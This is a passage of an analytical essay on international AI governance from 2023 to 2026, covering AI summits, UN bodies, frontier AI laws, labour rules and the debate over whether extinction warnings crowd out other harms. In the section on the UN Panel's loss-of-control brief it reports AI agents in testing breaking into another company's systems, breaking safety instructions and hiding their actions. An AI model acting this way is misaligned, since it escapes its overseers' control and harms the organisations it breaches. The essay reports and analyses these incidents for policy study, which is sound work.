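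The emphasis changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), covers only civil uses of AI, as the earlier summits did. Its first listed priority was making AI accessible to narrow digital divides. Another was using AI in ways that benefit work and labour markets, and the signatories backed a network of observatories to study the effects on jobs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but didn't repeat the warning about catastrophe.

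Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China and France, signed the text, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the text wasn't clear enough about global governance and didn't adequately address national security. Neither refusal shows that the country cared less about jobs or access than the signatories did.

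New Delhi hosted the fourth summit, the first in the global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final declaration, which has seven "pillars", including human capital, access for social empowerment and "democratizing AI resources". On jobs, participants noted voluntary principles for reskilling and a guide to workforce development. On security, they recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures. The declaration contains nothing about catastrophe or loss of control, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

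| Summit | Catastrophe | Jobs | Access | Notable refusals or absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Possible from frontier AI, and especially urgent | Employment listed as an area where people use AI | Support for capacity in developing countries | None among the US, China, the EU and the UK |
| Seoul, 2024 | Severe risks, with examples | Not one of the three headline aims | Part of "inclusivity", a headline aim | China |
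| Paris, 2025 | No warning, but praise for earlier safety work | A stated priority | First on the list of priorities | US and UK |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Reskilling and training | The leading theme | None among the US, China, the EU and the UK |

Company pledges changed in the same way. In Seoul, companies promised to set danger thresholds for their models. In New Delhi, their commitments included sharing evidence on how AI affects jobs and skills (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*, 2026).

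The lists of signatories suggest that governments didn't stop worrying about catastrophe between 2023 and 2026. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 endorsed the New Delhi declaration (all but Nigeria and Türkiye). It's unlikely that nearly all of them came to think AI was safer just as the evidence of dangerous capabilities was growing. A simpler explanation for the change in the declarations is that each host chose the subject and more countries were invited. The New Delhi declaration has the support of 90 countries, most of which don't build frontier AI and have more to gain from talks about access to it. Safety work also continued outside the declarations, for example in the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley.

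The declarations are therefore better evidence of what governments will agree to in public than of what they fear most. The United States is the clearest example. It signed at Bletchley, refused to sign in Paris and signed again in New Delhi. White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but he could still support the declaration because it required nothing of his country.

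### The mandate in Resolution 79/325

The summits depend on whichever country offers to host, but the UN's work on AI has a written mandate, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), or Resolution 79/325. Member states adopted it on 26 August, creating the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

The General Assembly gave the Dialogue two purposes: helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, which are the UN's targets on poverty, health, education and similar matters, and closing digital divides within and between countries. It then listed seven subjects for discussion:

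- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between different countries' rules
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Safety is first on the list, but nothing in the resolution shows that the items are in order of priority. Neither catastrophe nor unemployment appears by name. A delegate could raise loss of control under safety or oversight, and job loss under economic implications, but the forum's stated purpose is development.

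The limit to non-military matters also affects how large the risks look. It excludes autonomous weapons and any use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reads it as also excluding chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military. The Panel's remit therefore includes a terrorist group's attempt to make a pathogen with AI, but not a state's biological weapons programme. Anyone using the Panel's work to estimate the total risk of an AI catastrophe would need other sources for the military risks.

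The organisers of the July 2026 meeting in Geneva grouped the seven subjects into four themes: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safety, and human rights. They put open-source software and open models under AI divides, not safety, according to the United Nations page for the Dialogue. The argument for open models, which is about access, therefore falls under a different theme from the safety argument against them.

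The General Assembly has put off agreeing on priorities until 2027. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York that May, are to lead consultations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that led to the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly may also decide during that review whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference.

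### What delegations asked for in Geneva

The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates together with China, told the meeting that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". Uruguay delivered its statement. The Group asked for four things:

- permanent support for building capacity, including the transfer of technology
- voluntary financing to pay for it
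- a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships as well as discussion
- better coordination across the UN

The statement called transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias essential, but said that countries also need concrete help to apply these principles. It proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. By that measure, the Dialogue could succeed without doing anything about catastrophic risk. The statement doesn't mention unemployment either, so developing countries that give catastrophic risk a lower priority don't necessarily put jobs first.

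One reason for this emphasis is dependence on foreign companies. Third World Network cites a RAND analysis of web traffic to the main language models, in which American models had about 93% of visits in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%. South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries could come to depend on outside technologies trained on their own national data.

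Civil society groups from the global South went further than the Group of 77, which mainly asked for a larger share in developing and governing AI. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two networks argued that a handful of American and Chinese corporations run AI in a way that repeats colonial patterns, taking labour, minerals, energy and water from poorer countries. They wanted publicly owned computing power, fair rules for data, action against corporate impunity, and an end to this "extractivism". They also asked governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate talks that gives every country duties but richer ones more. The networks questioned whether the present industry was legitimate at all, and they criticised Chinese companies as well as American ones, which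 the Group of 77 could hardly do because it negotiates alongside China.

The EU and Australia based their positions on human rights law. The 41 governments of the Freedom Online Coalition also wanted AI governance to be based on that law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. Three legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! read the delegations' statements and found no reference to human rights in those of the Group of 77, Japan or Türkiye. Uruguay, which read out the Group's statement, did refer to human rights law when it spoke for itself. Blocs leave out of their statements whatever their members can't agree on, so an omission is weak evidence of what any single member thinks.

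The United States has opposed giving the UN a large role. It let the General Assembly create the Panel by consensus in August 2025, but when the Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against. The United States objects to international control, but its own policy addresses some of the risks. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, calls for testing frontier models for national security risks and studying AI's effects on workers. It also makes exporting American AI to allies a foreign policy goal.

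China's emphasis depends on the occasion. Its ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke there about bridging AI divides, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

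An essay in a party journal makes it harder to argue that only Western governments and companies take extinction seriously, although it is not a law or a negotiating position. China can warn of extinction and call for wider access to AI without contradicting itself, but the two positions could conflict if someone proposed restricting the open models that Chinese companies release.

### Why delegations agreed about access

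Delegations kept returning to universal access to AI and the ability to govern it, according to an analysis on EJIL: Talk!. The analysis judged this to be the subject on which the Dialogue could produce actual commitments. Delegations were divided on human rights, and their statements included very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security.

The Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reached a similar view. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the Co-Chairs saw agreement emerging, none of which is preventing catastrophe: AI's promise for development, if people weigh it against the risks; the need to close divides in computing power, data and skills; respect for human rights,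 especially the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation.

Delegates did discuss the danger. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that participants in Geneva acknowledged the growing gap between what AI can do and how well anyone can manage its risks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Unlike the Co-Chairs, who had to report what delegations shared, he could choose his own priorities.

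The agreement on access is real, but it is limited evidence of what governments want. The General Assembly had set up the Dialogue to promote development and close digital divides, so most delegations came prepared to talk about those subjects. The same countries would have made different statements at a meeting with a security mandate. "Access" also covers conflicting aims. A country has access if it buys an American model through a cloud service or if it trains its own model on its own computers. The first arrangement suits an exporter of AI. The second would cost far more, but it is closer to what the Group of 77 wants when it asks for the capacity to shape the technology.

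### One report, two readings, and a brief on loss of control

The UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report was the scientific basis for the Geneva meeting. The resolution governing the panel allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, excludes UN employees, and requires one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they can disagree with their governments, but governments don't have to act on the panel's findings.

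In the executive summary, the experts wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This warning comes between a description of sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to chatbots and the erosion of reliable information, and a discussion of the concentration of wealth and power. In the chapters on particular fields, security comes between the economy and human rights. Neither order is a ranking by probability or harm.

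The experts also reported large gaps in the evidence on both catastrophe and jobs. They couldn't draw a clear conclusion about how AI affects the labour market, and they said the risk of non-state groups using AI to cause a pandemic was poorly understood. Ranking catastrophe against jobs would have meant comparing two quantities that, in their view, nobody can yet estimate with confidence.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't rank its findings, so readers have made their own rankings. The UN's web page for the report gives as its central warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Group of 77 told the Geneva meeting that the report confirmed developing countries' concerns about concentrated computing power and unequal capacity. Both are fair descriptions of what the experts found, and a government could cite the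 report in support of either priority.

The Panel's next publication was a much more focused brief, released on 21 September 2026 as world leaders gathered in New York. In July, the Panel's members had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments among the subjects they might cover in shorter thematic briefs. But that summer, AI agents that one company was testing broke into another company's computer systems, and the Panel made this the subject of its first brief.

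In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio described three conditions that could lead to loss of control:

1. An AI system has a goal that its developers didn't intend.
2. It has the capability to pursue that goal.
3. It operates in an environment that allows it to do so.

He said that all three had come together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory. The experts' immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Their graver one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better passwords and isolation would address the first problem, but might not help much with the second once agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

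The experts didn't predict a severe loss of control, but they warned against treating uncertainty about it as a sign that AI will remain controllable. People stopped the incident, so it is evidence that the early steps towards loss of control can happen outside a laboratory, but not that the later steps will. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one organisation could spread across borders. This view differs greatly from the development language of Resolution 79/325. If governments accept it, they will find it harder to leave loss of control out of the priorities they are due to discuss in 2027.

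### Laws on frontier developers

Governments have been more willing to single out catastrophe in binding rules. The three best-known examples come from the EU, California and New York.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

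A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. It names four risks that every company following its safety chapter must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The Act's definition extends to society as a whole, so a company could decide that mass unemployment was one of them, but the Code's drafters didn't include it among the four that companies must always assess. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. They took effect for new models in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's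 worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 is narrower. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes only harm above the threshold of deaths, injuries or property damage given earlier, and only if a frontier model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It makes a small provision for access by setting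 up a group to plan a public computing cluster for researchers and others.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators later amended it to follow California's law more closely. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

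| Law | Catastrophic harms it singles out | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, and evasion of control | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
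| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The two state laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

These rules give catastrophe legal priority, but they mostly regulate procedure. California requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. Under the EU's Code, companies propose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The penalties also differ. The UN Scientific Panel reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $47 billion in 2026. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, would equal about 11 minutes of that revenue. An EU fine of 3% would be about $1.4 billion.

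Not every AI law puts catastrophic risk first. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power and separate duties for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. China's binding rules have so far dealt mainly with content, for instance by requiring labels on AI-generated material.

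### Where employment appears in the law

Most AI rules about work concern how employers use AI to make decisions about people. The EU's AI Act classes systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring as high-risk. It requires testing, documentation and human oversight for these systems, and employers must tell workers before using them on them. Since February 2025, the EU has also banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, but it didn't propose postponing the duty to assess systemic risks.

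New York City has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, and California has applied its civil rights rules to automated employment decisions since October 2025. An EU directive on platform work gives workers such as couriers and drivers the right to have a person review important automated decisions, including account closures. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

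These rules protect people from unfair treatment by an AI system, but not from losing their jobs to one. For example, an employer that passes every bias audit could still stop hiring people.

If an insurer replaced 500 claims handlers at one office with AI, in the EU it would have to consult workers' representatives before the layoffs. In the United States, federal law would generally require 60 days' notice. New York State's notice form also asks employers whether AI or automation contributed to the layoffs, which may produce useful data. These rules give workers time to prepare but don't prevent the layoffs, and unemployment insurance then replaces part of their income for a while. The same rules and benefits would apply if the insurer had moved the jobs abroad.

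The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate standards, is the main international body responsible for employment. More than 100 countries have ratified its Employment Policy Convention of 1964, which commits them to pursue full, productive and freely chosen employment. In 2025 and 2026, ILO members negotiated standards for platform work, including how companies use automated systems to manage people. No comparable treaty or specialised UN agency covers catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

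Counting only AI laws therefore understates how much governments do about jobs. When language models arrived, ministries, courts, insurance schemes and an international organisation already dealt with employment, but legislators had to write new rules for loss of control because it had no such institutions. But much of labour law assumes that people who lose one job can eventually find another. If AI eliminated jobs faster than it created them, notice periods and retraining would help little, and the lack of employment rules in frontier AI laws would be a more serious gap. The evidence on jobs, which the UN Scientific Panel found mixed, doesn't yet show whether that will happen.

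### Why declarations and laws rank differently

A summit declaration needs the support of dozens of governments, and any of them can refuse to sign. Access to AI is easy to support in general terms, because most countries want more of it and a voluntary text obliges nobody to pay. Strong language on catastrophe implies that someone should restrict the most capable models, and those restrictions would fall mainly on companies in two countries. Legislators in California and the EU need only a majority of their own members or member governments. They also have power over AI developers that are based there or want to sell there. A country without frontier developers or a very large market could pass an identical law and have much less effect.

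Legislators also need someone to hold responsible. They can order a developer to test whether its model helps people make pathogens, and a regulator can check whether the developer did so. Responsibility for job loss is much harder to assign. If 10,000 businesses use the same model and each cuts three jobs, 30,000 people lose their jobs, but no business has made a mass layoff and the developer has dismissed nobody. Taxes, insurance and training suit this kind of harm better than duties on the developer.

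Low cost also helps explain why catastrophic risk has a place in the law. Safety rules for frontier AI apply to a few very rich companies, which had already promised in Seoul to do much of what California's SB 53 now requires, so the law was comparatively cheap to pass. A serious attempt to protect incomes would need public money, which legislators would have to take from taxpayers or other programmes.

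The order reverses when priority is measured by spending. American states pay out more than $30 billion in unemployment benefits in an ordinary year, though hardly any of that money was set aside with AI in mind. No government spends close to that much on preventing an AI catastrophe.

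## Does attention to extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of extinction warnings argue that focusing on extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI already causes. This distraction argument is mainly about resources that nobody has committed yet, such as news coverage, research grants and the time of officials who write new rules, rather than established budgets like those for unemployment benefits.

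The argument that attention to extinction crowds out other harms is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made an early version of it in the journal *Nature* in 2016, and Crawford later co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The argument spread in 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others began to warn the public about advanced AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should stop mistaking science fiction for science and deal with today's problems. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made a similar argument.

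In a 2024 paper on the ideologies they see behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that nobody can test AGI for safety because nobody has defined it. They also argued that its developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability for products that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

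Attention to extinction could crowd out other harms because legislatures pass few technology laws and few officials understand AI. Extinction is so much worse than anything else that it can take priority over almost any other harm, however thin the evidence. The people neglected as a result are likely to be those with little influence, such as applicants whom a biased hiring system has rejected. Governments would also miss the chance to practise on present systems before they have to control more dangerous ones. One can accept this argument and still believe that extinction is possible and that the people who warn of it are sincere.

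A version of this argument also comes from the global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' focus on extinction can attract more investment to the digital economy while poorer countries suffer the consequences, and cites online misinformation in Kenya as a harm already under way. It also cites a UK House of Lords committee that called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. However, the committee thought catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out.

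Critics often argue that talk of extinction draws public attention away from other harms, takes money and policy time from them, and benefits the companies that engage in it. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Do extinction headlines make people care less about other harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the claim about public attention. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

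Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

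Participants then rated extinction-type outcomes, immediate harms and benefits. The questions varied between experiments, but the main ones covered AI's capability to cause each outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years, and its impact if it happened. In February and June, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time:

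| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, from 1 to 5 | Up 0.18 (February) | Up 0.12, but not significant after correction |
| Likelihood, from 1 to 10 | Up 0.36 (May), but not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact, from 1 to 10 | Down 0.42 (May), just short of significance after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |

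The correction allows for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance, since with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Only the drop of 0.42 fits the distraction argument, and it didn't recur in June. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction stories add a worry without removing the others.

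That is good evidence about how one set of headlines affects readers, but crowding out could happen in ways the experiments couldn't detect. A person can rate every harm 9 out of 10, but a newspaper has limited space. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring, readers don't see the second story. Comparing people who read extinction headlines with people who read none doesn't measure that effect. The experiments also lasted minutes, while the public has heard warnings for several years. Hoes and Gilardi did measure some things closer to a choice, including rankings of harms and willingness to sign a petition, but their article concentrates on the separate ratings.

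The experiments apply even less directly to legislatures. A voter can worry about extinction without worrying less about unemployment, but a committee has time for a limited number of hearings. Its members also respond to lobbyists, party leaders and recent scandals, so their agenda can change while average public concern stays the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Counting news stories, hearings and bills before and after 2023 would be a more direct test.

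People who want to mobilise the public have found extinction a fairly weak message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raised concern more than those about extinction. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. If so, extinction is less able to dominate public debate than critics fear.

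### What do people worry about most?

Polls show how prominent extinction is in public opinion, but the results vary with the question asked. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of American adults taken in September, after news of AI agents escaping control. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June, and Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) describes one of 2,010 Australians.

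| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | People 52%, AI agents 33% |
| YouGov | How concerned are you about each of these effects of technology? | Misinformation 84%, privacy 83%, government surveillance 76%, end of the human race 41% |
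| Jain | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
| Jain | What are your top two issues? | 6% included AI |
| Minderoo | How important to you personally are the following issues? | Digital privacy 87%, the future of employment 83%, misinformation 80%, AI 68% |

(The questions are paraphrased except Minderoo's, and its percentages combine "very" and "moderately" important.)

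The share of Americans who fear extinction is 73%, 41% or 27%, depending on the poll. Much of the gap probably comes from the verbs in the questions. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked about a technology that "will cause" the end of the human race. YouGov's question covers every technology, including nuclear weapons, so it should have produced the higher figure if both polls had used the same verbs.

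Asking people to rate each harm separately also favours harms that worry nearly everyone a little, while asking them to choose one favours harms that some people consider overwhelming. Suppose that all of 100 people are concerned about privacy, 70 about jobs and 40 about extinction. Separate ratings would put privacy first and extinction last. If each person then had to choose their greatest worry, 45 might choose jobs, 35 extinction and 20 privacy, which would put extinction ahead of privacy without anyone changing their mind.

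Few people may also prioritize extinction risk when they have to choose among issues. In the poll Jain describes, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two issues, while only about 2% thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two. They were choosing among all political issues, including ones that affect them every month. Jain and a colleague suggest that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects, and that opinion could then change quickly. At least for now, extinction doesn't seem to be taking much political attention from other issues.

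Job loss usually ranks high among public fears about AI, whichever method pollsters use. It was the leading fear among nearly 52,000 Americans in a survey that YouGov ran for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025 (The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*). King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain worried about AI's economic effects and half expected them to be worse than a normal recession. An international poll by the research firm Public First found that job loss, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears, and that worry about white-collar and entry-level jobs was especially acute in advanced economies (GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*). When YouGov let Britons raise concerns in their own words, 32% mentioned misuse such as fraud and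 deepfakes, and 26% mentioned ethics, fairness and social impact.

Fear for jobs has grown as warnings of extinction have spread. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. The share of American liberals who worry that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives who do has barely changed, at 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). The growth of both fears makes it seem unlikely that one is crowding out the other, though these trends can't show what would have happened without the warnings.

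### Does extinction take money and policy time?

Crowding out is more plausible with money, because a dollar spent on reducing extinction risk can't also be spent on reducing other harms. But the available figures cover single funders, not the whole field.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety and expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. About half is for global health charities. The $36.6 million grant in the headline went to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, founded Humanity AI to support work on other subjects, such as democracy, education and labour. They pledged $500 million over five years, or an average of $100 million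 a year, which is almost three times Redwood's grant.

Staff numbers are also incomplete. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but there appears to be no similar estimate for bias, privacy or employment. People working on those subjects would be difficult to count because they are spread across data protection authorities, trade unions, civil rights groups and labour ministries. It is therefore impossible to say which side has more money or people worldwide.

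Even complete funding totals wouldn't show crowding out without some idea of where the money would otherwise have gone. If a foundation moves $10 million from audits of hiring software to research on loss of control, work on present AI harms loses $10 million. If the money comes from malaria prevention instead, the loss falls on people at risk of malaria, and work on present AI harms is unaffected. Some of the donors most worried about extinction came from global health, so the second case may be at least as common as the first.

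Some of the money also pays for influence over what journalists and officials notice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian. Its donors include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI (Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*). Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* cites a 2023 report that a group Open Philanthropy had effectively created was funding fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. These programmes could shift an institution's agenda without changing public opinion. But a funded reporter on AI safety could add to a newsroom's coverage instead of replacing a story about jobs, and neither article shows which happened.

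The evidence is mixed on whether attention to extinction takes policymakers' time away from other harms. The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's hiring rules but not its duties on systemic risk, as the distraction argument would predict. But the Commission attributed the delay to technical standards that weren't ready. At the AI summits, the early attention to catastrophe didn't keep other subjects off the agenda for long.

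Critics see the same problem in the UN Scientific Panel's July report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, ask why the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth. They also think it undervalues laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms, and that this could push governments towards improvised measures like the US export-control order of June 2026, which made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. They criticize the Panel, too, for not explaining how it chose and weighted its subjects.

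Defenders of work on extinction reply that concern about one AI harm usually supports concern about others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this case and cites Hoes and Gilardi. Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for discussing both extinction and other harms. The reply is strongest where one rule, such as a duty to report incidents, would help with both, and weaker where a small regulator has to choose which of two investigations to open.

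### Do extinction warnings serve AI companies?

Nature's editors thought so. They argued that if people picture AI as an all-powerful machine, countries will compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also argued that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that industry leaders are inconsistent: if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. Executives usually answer that less careful rivals would carry on without them, which may be true but also suits their companies' interests.

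In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators say the two companies appear to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, made the harsher charge that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company had supported California's SB 53, whose most demanding duties fall only on large developers.

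Amodei's answer addresses the charge about small rivals, at least for that law. It doesn't rule out a milder kind of capture, in which leading companies persuade legislators to adopt rules that match what the companies already do. Sacks thinks the warnings produce too much regulation, whereas Nature's editors feared too little. A company might want weak rules that still keep out competitors, but critics would need to show this for each law.

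If AI companies hoped their warnings would earn trust or help them avoid regulation, they have not persuaded the American public. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down.

The companies' motives also don't show whether the danger is real. Many of the AI researchers who take extinction seriously work at universities. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. The companies' conflict of interest is a reason to look for evidence from people without one, and to keep the companies from writing the rules alone.

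### Who pays the people assessing the risk?

Finding people without a conflict of interest to investigate AI companies is getting harder. After OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and the evaluator METR to investigate the incident, which was also the subject of the UN Scientific Panel's September brief. Redwood depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune. According to TNW, much of the next wave of AI philanthropy will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so the budget for checking these companies could shrink if their value fell. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He defended philanthropy's role, arguing that governments move slowly and the companies shouldn't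 regulate themselves.

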